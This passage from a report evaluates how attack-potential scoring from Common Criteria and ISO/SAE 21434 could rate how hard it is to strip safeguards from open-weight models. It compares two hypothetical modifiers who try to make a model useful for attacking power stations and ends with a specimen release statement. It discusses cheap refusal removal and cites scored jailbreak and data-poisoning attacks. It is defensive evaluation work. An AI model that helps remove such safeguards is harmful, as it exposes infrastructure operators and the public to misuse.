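A description of a safeguard earns no credit under this rule. For example, Breier and Hou describe a protection that checked a cipher for single flipped bits but was ineffective against lasers, which typically flip several neighbouring bits at once.

The rule would work well for open-weight models. If a new model's only safeguard is trained refusal, an evaluator could start it in the Basic band, because people have cheaply removed such refusals from many similar models. The developer could raise the rating by publishing tests on the released weights. This makes the developer responsible for supplying evidence, which it is best placed to do. However, the rule may underrate a good safeguard from a small developer that can't afford the tests.

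### Whether two evaluators would give the same score

Evaluators can disagree because they find different attacks or because they score the same attack differently. The first kind of disagreement is easier to settle, because if one laboratory breaks a model and another fails, the working attack determines the rating, provided that someone can repeat it. Repeating an attack does not settle a disagreement about how to score it.

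No published study appears to have measured how often independent evaluators give the same attack potential or attack feasibility score for smartcards, cars or software. Breier and Hou say they did not measure consistency between analysts and leave a study with independent teams to future work. The available evidence covers how much a score can change and agreement on other scales.

#### One attack with four ratings in the car industry

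The car industry's cybersecurity standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes a version of the attack potential table among its example methods. This version adds up the same five factors, with slightly different steps for time, and converts the total into a feasibility rating, which is higher for easier attacks.

Breier and Hou use this table to rate an electromagnetic pulse attack on a car's computer that has no specific protection against such pulses. The pulse is meant to disrupt the computer's check of software being installed or started. They give knowledge a score of 0 throughout.

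| Assumed attacker | Time | Expertise | Opportunity | Equipment | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First to develop the attack, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 27 | Very low |
| Follower who owns the car or has a spare unit | 1 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 11 | High |
| Follower in a repair workshop | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| Follower with no right to touch the car | 1 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 21 | Low |

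The four ratings differ because they are based on different assumptions about who is attacking and what others have already published, not because anyone made an arithmetical mistake. An analyst who doesn't state those assumptions can defend any of the four ratings.

According to Breier and Hou, Greiner and colleagues reported in 2022, from a car supplier's perspective, that the attack potential method gives inconsistent results that often do not reflect reality. Greiner's group singled out window of opportunity as a factor that analysts interpret in very different ways.

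For a model with public weights, opportunity, the factor with the worst reputation, is 0 for everyone, so the three followers in the table would all score 11. The first attacker would still score 16 points more than a follower, which is another reason to report identification and exploitation separately. Evaluators of models would also have new questions to disagree about, such as whether a rented cluster is specialised or bespoke equipment and whether an AI agent counts as an expert.

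#### Agreement on threats to AI agents

The best recent figures on agreement come from a scale for severity, not effort. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) uses AIVSS to score threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments. AIVSS averages two numbers between 0 and 10, then adjusts the result. The first is a score from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual measure of how serious a software flaw is. The second is the sum of ten ratings, each 0, 0.5 or 1, for features of the agent such as its autonomy and use of tools.

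Eight people from universities and industry independently rated threats from a set of 25. All eight rated five of the threats, and the other 20 were split into two batches of ten, each rated by half the group, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters chose values for the individual factors, and the researchers calculated the scores and severity bands from those values.

| Measure | Result | 95% interval |
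|---|---|---|
| Pairs of raters whose factors led to the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |
| Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement (1 is perfect) | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Ratings that matched the original researcher's band | 111 of 120 | Not given |

The results suggest that people can apply a detailed rubric consistently after a little practice with two worked examples. But the 92% figure is less reassuring than it looks, because raters will often agree by chance when most threats fall in the same band, and the interval for the chance-corrected measure extends down to 0.52.

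Evaluators would probably disagree more about attack potential ratings than about AIVSS scores, because the attack potential bands are narrow compared with the steps between levels. A half-step on one AIVSS agent feature moves the final score by about 0.24 (0.5 ÷ 2 × 0.97), so it takes about twelve half-steps to cross the Medium band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9. In the Common Criteria table, moving from proficient to expert adds three points, which is the distance from the bottom to the top of the Enhanced-Basic band (10 to 13).

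Small disagreements also accumulate. If two evaluators have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of three ratings (time, expertise and equipment), and these chances are independent, they will agree on all three only 73% of the time (0.9³). Some differences will cancel out or leave the band unchanged, but one evaluator could easily score a modification at 14 and another at 11.

The raters in *Beyond the Mandate* also received a description of each threat and the system it applied to. They did not have to discover the attack, decide whether it had worked or estimate how long it would take. A Common Criteria evaluator has to do all three, and evaluators could disagree on any of them. Users of CVSS don't always agree even on basic features of common software flaws, such as whether an attack needs the victim to do something.

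### Scales that barely separate attacks

High agreement means little if a scale gives nearly everything the same score. Breier and Hou show this with the other two example methods in the car standard. Under both, every attack that needs physical access is rated as having very low feasibility, whether the target is an open debugging port or a key inside a specially evaluated chip. Analysts using either method would agree perfectly on these attacks, but their ratings wouldn't distinguish between them.

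Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, found a milder form of the problem for language models. They collected 56 attacks, eight of each of seven types, including using prompts to bypass a model's rules, copying a model and poisoning training data. They scored every attack with four general vulnerability rating systems, including CVSS, and found that the scores varied little. Systems with broadly worded factors separated the attacks better than those with fixed, technical categories.

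Three language models did the scoring, so these results are not evidence of whether human evaluators would agree. The researchers averaged the models' answers and checked their reasoning. They validated this procedure on nine known software flaws, where the scores were close to existing ones but not identical. Averaging can also reduce variation, so some of the similarity in the scores may come from the method rather than the rating systems.

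Later work such as AIVSS has added factors specific to AI, but sorting threats remains difficult. *Beyond the Mandate* found that 8 of 48 threats reached the High band. In one example, an attacker's reuse of a payment authorisation scored 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several agents acting at once, both Medium.

The attack potential table avoids some of these faults because it measures effort, but most of the published modification experiments received similar scores on it too. A study of agreement should therefore include attacks that differ widely in effort, and report both how often raters agree and how well their scores distinguish the attacks.

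### Written reasons for each factor

A defender of the table can reply that the total matters less than the reasons behind it. If evaluators explain the value they give each factor, a reader can see where they differ. Andrukiewicz and Krawiec published such an explanation for their 29-point test. They used a scoring scheme designed for software, which gives specialised equipment 2 points instead of the general table's 4.

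| Factor | Value | Points | Reason given, in brief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | More than a month | 7 | Two kinds of software to investigate, with extensive automated testing |
| Expertise | Multiple experts | 8 | The attack required complex software |
| Knowledge | Critical | 11 | The evaluators reviewed the source code |
| Access | Easy | 1 | An ordinary user account was enough |
| Equipment | Specialised software | 2 | Same reason as for expertise |
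| Total | | 29 | |

Readers can challenge the score because the reasons for it are stated. Under the general Common Criteria rules, the "multiple experts" rating requires experts from strictly different fields, and needing to write complex software does not show that an attack needs them. A rating of one expert would score 6 points. Source code that a whole development team can read would normally count as sensitive, which is worth 7 points instead of 11. Those two changes bring the total to 23, which is High instead of Beyond High. The same software also earns points under both expertise and equipment, which may count the same effort twice.

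The laboratory may still be right. It may know that very few people can see the code, or that the work needed specialists from separate fields. A reader who had only the number 29 couldn't have raised these questions, which the laboratory can answer without repeating the test.

Written reasons would be even more useful for models, because so many values depend on assumptions that readers can check. If an evaluator writes "Expertise 3, because a free tool performs the modification and its manual explains the settings", a critic can check both claims.

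Two problems remain even when evaluators explain their ratings. Evaluators can explain only the attacks they thought of, so careful reasons for a 20-point attack don't rule out a 5-point attack that nobody tried. People who rely on ratings also often see only the level. A law or hosting platform that accepted only models rated Moderate or above would reject a model at 13 points and accept it at 14, even if two competent evaluators could easily disagree on which score it deserved and both justify their answers well.

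Written reasons make disagreements between evaluators easier to resolve, but they don't show how common those disagreements are. A study like the one in *Beyond the Mandate* could measure this at modest cost. Researchers could give several laboratories the same detailed accounts of 20 or 30 modifications, from a one-day removal of refusals to a project lasting months, and compare their scores on each factor. In a second, more expensive stage, they could give the laboratories only the model weights and a success criterion, then compare both the attacks the laboratories found and their scores.

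## Adding the scores up, and other ways to state a modifier's means

Under Common Criteria, the evaluator needs a total because the pass mark is a single number. A developer who only wants to state what it assumes about modifiers could report the factor values without adding them, or use a different measure.

### What a single number is good for

A total ranks all attacks on one scale, so an evaluator can compare any two, even if one takes longer and the other takes more skill. Rules can then refer to a threshold, and a developer can make a claim as short as "resists attackers with Moderate attack potential". In European certification, for example, a certificate at the "substantial" level covers AVA_VAN.1 or 2, and one at the "high" level covers AVA_VAN.3, 4 or 5.

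A number also makes it faster to sort through a lot of material. Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro describe this problem from inside Italy's national cybersecurity agency in *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification*. About 40,700 new software vulnerabilities appeared in public databases in 2024. The holder of a European certificate is supposed to assess each one that might apply to the certified product, and can accept those that would take a more capable attacker than the product has to resist. Once an evaluator has calculated a vulnerability's attack potential, deciding whether to accept it takes one comparison with the level the product has to resist.

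Calculating attack potential is slow. Malacario and colleagues tried to predict a vulnerability's attack potential band from its existing severity score, and their formula gave the right band for 12 of 20 vulnerabilities. They deliberately chose vulnerabilities that the same evaluator had rated, because different evaluators might have interpreted the factors differently.

### Two modifiers with 16 points each

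Suppose a developer wants to release the invented model described earlier, which has 30 billion parameters and programs well but knows almost nothing about power station control systems. The developer claims that nobody working within a stated budget can make it useful for attacking a power station, and considers two modifiers.

The programmer works alone for four months, is proficient in machine learning, and uses public tools on a home computer with one GPU. The team has experts in machine learning and in industrial control, rents 7,500 H100s for four days, and finishes everything within a week.

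| Factor | Programmer | Team |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to four months: 13 | Up to a week: 1 |
| Expertise | Proficient: 3 | Multiple experts: 8 |
| Knowledge | Public: 0 | Public: 0 |
| Opportunity | Private copy: 0 | Private copy: 0 |
| Equipment | Standard: 0 | Bespoke: 7 |
| Total | 16, Moderate | 16, Moderate |

If the programmer's method works, many other people could use it. If 10,000 people have the same means, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying the method and publishing the result, at least one of them almost certainly will. The developer should then expect an altered copy to be public about four months after release, and should publish the weights only if that would be acceptable.

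If only the team's method works, perhaps 20 organisations could use it. At the same odds, the chance that any of them publishes a copy is about 2%. The developer's main concern is then whether one of those organisations would gain an ability it could not easily get elsewhere. If those organisations could all hire people who already know how to attack a power station, the developer might publish the weights anyway. Delaying publication by a few months to let power companies prepare would also do more good against the programmer, whose method takes months, than against the team, which has a one-week deadline.

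A threshold can't distinguish these cases. A rule that allows publication when no attack rated below 14 points succeeds would allow it in both, and the same rule with a threshold of 20 would forbid it in both.

### What adding the points assumes

The levels of each factor are ranked. For example, an expert knows more than a proficient person, who knows more than a layman. The ranking doesn't establish how far apart the levels are, but adding the points requires specifying those distances.

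Different point values could keep the levels in the same order but change the results. If multiple experts scored 12 instead of 8, the team's total would be 20, which is High. If multiple experts scored 7 and bespoke equipment 5, the total would be 13, which is Enhanced-Basic. The programmer would score 16 in both cases, so the choice of points decides which modifier looks stronger.

ENISA's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025) shows how adding scores can go wrong even within one factor. These devices, such as payment terminals, have an enclosure that detects tampering. A sample with working firmware scores 2 points and one without it scores 1. The evaluator multiplies by 1.5 for two samples of a kind and by 2 for three or four. An attack that needs two of each kind scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 1.5 = 4.5. Four working samples score 2 × 2 = 4, although they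 should be harder to get. ENISA therefore tells evaluators to use the lower score.

Adding the scores also treats the factors as independent, although having more of one often reduces the need for another. Evaluators have to use the lowest-scoring combination, which identifies the right version of an attack, but a single change can still lower the scores for several factors at once.

In *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026), an attack that relies on a vehicle's confidential design data scores 21 in the car industry's version of the table. A version that doesn't need the data scores 8, which raises the attack's feasibility from Low to High. Confidential knowledge is worth only 7 points in that table, so at least 6 of the 13 points lost came from other factors. For a model, a leaked set of expert training examples could similarly remove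 points for both time and expertise, even if the developer had counted them as independent obstacles.

Breier and Hou cite earlier work on machine learning models in automated driving, in which Schröder and Breier concluded that an attacker's effort cannot be expressed as a single value. The examples of the programmer and the team support that view, because tables designed for different products rank the two differently.

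| Scoring table | Programmer | Team | Harder attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Common Criteria | 13 + 3 + 0 = 16 | 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 | Neither |
| Cars, ISO/SAE 21434 | 17 + 3 + 0 = 20 | 1 + 8 + 7 = 16 | Programmer's |
| Security boxes, identification phase | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 | 2 + 5 + 3 = 10 or more | Team's |

Each sum adds the points for time, expertise and equipment. The security-box row leaves out the points for obtaining a sample, which are the same for both modifiers. It counts the team's rented cluster as specialised equipment, as the rules suggest for rentable bespoke equipment. Counting it as bespoke would widen the gap between the two modifiers' scores.

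### How other industries revise their tables

People who use these tables can reply that nobody expects the points to be exact. They apply a table, see where its ratings seem wrong, and revise it.

The February 2025 version of the rules for security boxes revised the points for access to samples, based on experience reported by European certification bodies. The rules also generate such experience regularly, because evaluators have to justify each value, the developer can challenge the calculation before certification, and the certification body decides if they can't agree.

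The bands also appear to have shifted. In *Addendum to CEM*, Bergé and Furgel (2015) proposed a table for separation kernels, which are programs that keep other software on the same machine isolated. They described their bands as in line with those for security boxes at the time.

| The product resists attackers up to | Separation kernels, 2015 | Security boxes, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No rating | 0 to 11 | 0 to 13.5 |
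| Basic | 12 to 17 | 14 to 15.5 |
| Enhanced-Basic | 18 to 24 | 16 to 24.5 |
| Moderate | 25 to 30 | 25 to 34.5 |
| High | 30 and over | 35 and over |

If the easiest successful attack scored 32, the product would resist High attackers under the 2015 bands but only Moderate ones under the 2025 bands. At 17 points, the rating would instead rise from Basic to Enhanced-Basic. The comparison is rough because the two tables award points for access differently. The 2015 bands also overlap at 30, so that score could mean either Moderate or High.

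The car industry's example table, in ISO/SAE 21434, keeps the general Common Criteria points for expertise, knowledge, opportunity and equipment, and the boundaries at 14, 20 and 25. It merges the two lowest bands into one, called High feasibility, and has fewer steps for time. An attack that takes up to a month scores 4, and one that takes between one and six months scores 17.

That jump can change an attack's rating. An expert who needs two months and specialised equipment scores 7 + 6 + 4 = 17 in the general table, which is Moderate. In the car table the same attack scores 17 + 6 + 4 = 27, which is Very low feasibility, the rating for the hardest attacks. Breier and Hou report that some critics of the method have proposed new scales, while others estimate window of opportunity by simulation instead of judgement.

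Changing the weights may matter less when an attack's factors rise together. In *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination*, Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting (2025) tested HEAVENS, a rival method for rating attacks on cars. It gives 0 to 3 points for each of four factors and leaves out time. After they matched its levels to the standard's, the two methods gave the same rating for 189 of the 256 possible combinations of points and differed by one level for the other 67.

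But the test couldn't include anyone like the programmer. To compare the methods, Röttgermann and colleagues set the points for time at half the sum of the other four factors. The programmer has 3 points from those factors, so time would have scored 1.5 instead of 13. The two methods agree well partly because this formula gives a low time score to any attack that needs little skill or equipment.

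The car industry is also working on a way to set a target for how feasible an attack should be. GlobalPlatform's *Overview of ISO PAS 8475* (2025) describes "targeted attack feasibility", the rating a component should have once its protections are in place. *ISO/SAE DPAS 8475* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, lists the specification as a draft dated July 2026. A model developer could set a similar target before training a safeguard, then report whether the tests supported it.

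### Evidence for setting thresholds for models

Revising a table for models would require records of what happened after earlier ratings. One useful measure is the time between a model's release and the first public copy that meets the success criterion. If models rated Moderate usually have such a copy within two weeks, the points or the bands are wrong. This evidence is easy to collect for the removal of refusals, since people publish many altered models. It is weaker for dangerous new abilities, because a group that succeeds may not tell anyone.

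Trials with people of known ability would provide more direct evidence. Researchers could recruit proficient programmers, give each the same model, one GPU and a month, and count how many meet a harmless criterion that is about as hard to meet as the dangerous one. A certification authority could then rate a model above a band if fewer than 5% of people with that band's means succeed.

This takes more participants than one might expect. If nobody succeeds in *n* independent attempts, the highest success rate still consistent with the result at 95% confidence is

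1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If all 20 participants in a test fail, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 14%. Getting the limit below 5% takes 59 participants, all failing. A test of that size might be affordable with programmers using home computers, but it is impossible with teams that each spend $2 million, so thresholds for expensive attacks will depend much more on judgement.

How much resistance is enough depends on the harm the modified model could do and on who would want to do it, so neither kind of evidence can determine it. A model that could help shut down a power grid needs a higher threshold than one that could help someone deface websites.

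### Reporting a profile

A profile, which Common Criteria already permits, gives the level of each factor without the total. The programmer and the team have the same total but different profiles, so a reader can tell from the profile which one a claim covers.

Profiles can also be compared without points. Breier and Hou say that one attack path dominates another if it can cause at least as much damage and doesn't need a higher level of any factor. Suppose somebody publishes a tool that lets a proficient person do the programmer's work in a week on the same computer. The new method dominates both the programmer's and the team's, because it needs no more time, skill or equipment than either. An evaluator who finds that it works can stop examining the other two for the same harm.

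Breier and Hou distinguish between cases where the developer can remove the easier attack path and cases where it can't. An engineer might close an open debugging port in a car and then reassess the harder attacks. A model developer can do something similar, but only before release.

A profile doesn't rank the programmer's method against the team's, because one needs more time and the other needs more skill and equipment. This seems right for a release decision, but it means nobody can sort all models into a single list.

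It also changes what counts as disproving a claim. Let *b* be the profile a developer declares and *v*(*a*) the profile that a successful attack *a* requires. The claim is false if some successful attack has

*v*(*a*) ≤ *b* for every factor.

If the team succeeds, that disproves a developer's claim of resistance to attackers with 16 points, but not a claim only that the programmer will fail, because the programmer doesn't have the team's experts or machines.

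The narrower claim is more informative but easier to abuse, because a developer could declare only the profile its model resists. To prevent this, developers could agree on a few standard profiles, such as a lone programmer and a funded team, and report results for all of them. A developer could add other profiles but not leave out any of the standard ones.

### Money and compute

Stating means in money clearly separates the two modifiers. The team uses 7,500 × 96 = 720,000 H100-hours, which cost about $2.0 million at the October 2026 price of $2.74 per hour. The programmer's home GPU runs for at most 2,880 hours. Even if it were as fast as an H100, the team would use at least 250 times as much compute.

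Money has an advantage over points because markets set the rate at which people exchange one resource for another. Suppose the programmer works 600 hours at $50 an hour, and the team's ten members work 40 hours each at $150 an hour. Labour then costs $30,000 for the programmer and $60,000 for the team. With compute included, the totals are about $38,000 and $2.03 million, so the team's attack costs roughly 50 times as much.

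Some means can't be priced this way. The programmer may work unpaid and have almost no money. The team may find that qualified engineers refuse to help attack power stations at any salary, or that it can't buy a manufacturer's private manuals. A developer who states only a budget of $2 million also doesn't specify whether the group has a week or a year to spend it.

A modifier's means are easier to check when stated in compute alone, because evaluators can measure GPU-hours and repeat a run. This also avoids some arguments over categories. In 2015, Bergé and Furgel listed a PC with several GPUs as specialised equipment, but that label is a poor guide to how much work such a machine can do today. Compute leaves out skill, however, so a figure in GPU-hours works best as one line of a profile.

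### Actor tiers and legal duties

The four tiers in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, described earlier, are easier to discuss than profiles. The programmer, with one machine and public tools, counts as a skilled developer. The team is harder to place because it can do everything expected of a professional team and has a budget close to that of a well-resourced actor, but lacks the proprietary data that the top tier is supposed to have.

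The tiers don't account for time. A skilled developer with a free afternoon is in the same tier as one with four free months, although only the second could carry out the programmer's attack. The tiers also don't account for people who use an AI agent to do work that once took a professional team.

Tiers are more useful for deciding which modifiers to consider. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* points out that publishing the weights exposes a model to every tier at once, and recommends judging the model's abilities by what a well-resourced actor could get from it. A developer following this advice would have to test the model with the team's resources, even if the programmer had already failed.

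The framework links the result to three zones. A developer can fully release a model if its risk is broadly acceptable both as published and after modification. If the risk is tolerable only with further measures, the developer can restrict access or release the model in stages. If the model crosses a red line, the developer suspends the release. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first letting vetted security partners evaluate the model, then widening access, and finally publishing the weights. For the invented model, the team's success could rule out full release even if every lone programmer failed.

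European law classifies modifiers differently. According to the framework, the Code of Practice under the EU's AI Act treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider once the changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Providers of openly licensed models with systemic risk must evaluate them, run adversarial tests, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections.

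This rule determines who has legal duties. It doesn't measure how dangerous a modified model is or how hard it was to modify. The programmer and the team could both become providers, or neither could, depending on how much they changed the model. A criminal who qualifies as a provider is also unlikely to file the reports. A developer therefore can't use the rule to estimate what modifiers can do.

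### A specimen statement

The best way to describe the two modifiers is with profiles that add entries for compute and data and keep the totals for comparison. The statement below uses such profiles for the invented release. All its names, dates and results are invented, but the GPU price is real.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | Alder-30B, version 1.0, full weights, 1 February 2027 |
| Date of statement | 20 January 2027 |
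| Safeguards | Trained refusal to write malicious software; no documents on power station control systems in the training data |
| Success criterion | With web search but no supplied documents, the modified model completes at least 12 of 20 simulated control-system tasks and keeps at least 80% of its original programming score |
| Result before modification | 2 of 20 tasks |
| Modifier A: lone programmer | Four months; proficient in machine learning, layman in industrial control; public knowledge; private copy of the weights; one home GPU for up to 2,880 hours; public data. Total: 16 |
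| Modifier B: funded team | One week; experts in machine learning and industrial control; public knowledge; private copy of the weights; 720,000 H100-hours, or $2.0 million at $2.74 an hour; public data and 500 examples written by the team. Total: 16 |
| AI help | Both modifiers can use any coding agent on public sale on the date of this statement |
| Claim | Neither modifier can meet the success criterion |
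| Tests as modifier A | Two outside laboratories made 40 attempts each, using 2,880 GPU-hours per laboratory. Best result: 5 of 20 |
| Tests as modifier B | The developer's staff and three outside control engineers made six attempts in one week, using 720,000 H100-hours in all. Best result: 9 of 20 |
| No claim | Refusals. A proficient person can remove them in a day (3 points, Basic) |
| Not tested | Private equipment manuals; more than one week of work by modifier B |
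| Effort to reuse a modified copy | A 15-gigabyte download and a home GPU; no special skill |
| Alternatives | The best other open-weight model completed 8 of 20 tasks after the same tests as modifier B |
| Next review | 20 July 2027, or sooner if someone publishes a stronger method or private manuals leak |
| Decision | Publish the full weights. The developer accepts the risk from modifiers with more time or data than A and B |

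A hosting platform worried about altered copies spreading among ordinary users would look first at modifier A, whose best result was well below 12. A power company would probably pay more attention to modifier B, the team that reached 9 tasks in a week, only three short of 12.

The power company might also ask about a group with modifier B's experts and cluster and modifier A's four months. This group would score 13 + 8 + 7 = 28 points, which is Beyond High, and could use about 30 times as much compute as modifier B by running the cluster for all four months. The statement doesn't cover such a group. A company that considers one likely would need to ask for further tests or protect its control systems on the assumption that the modification will succeed.
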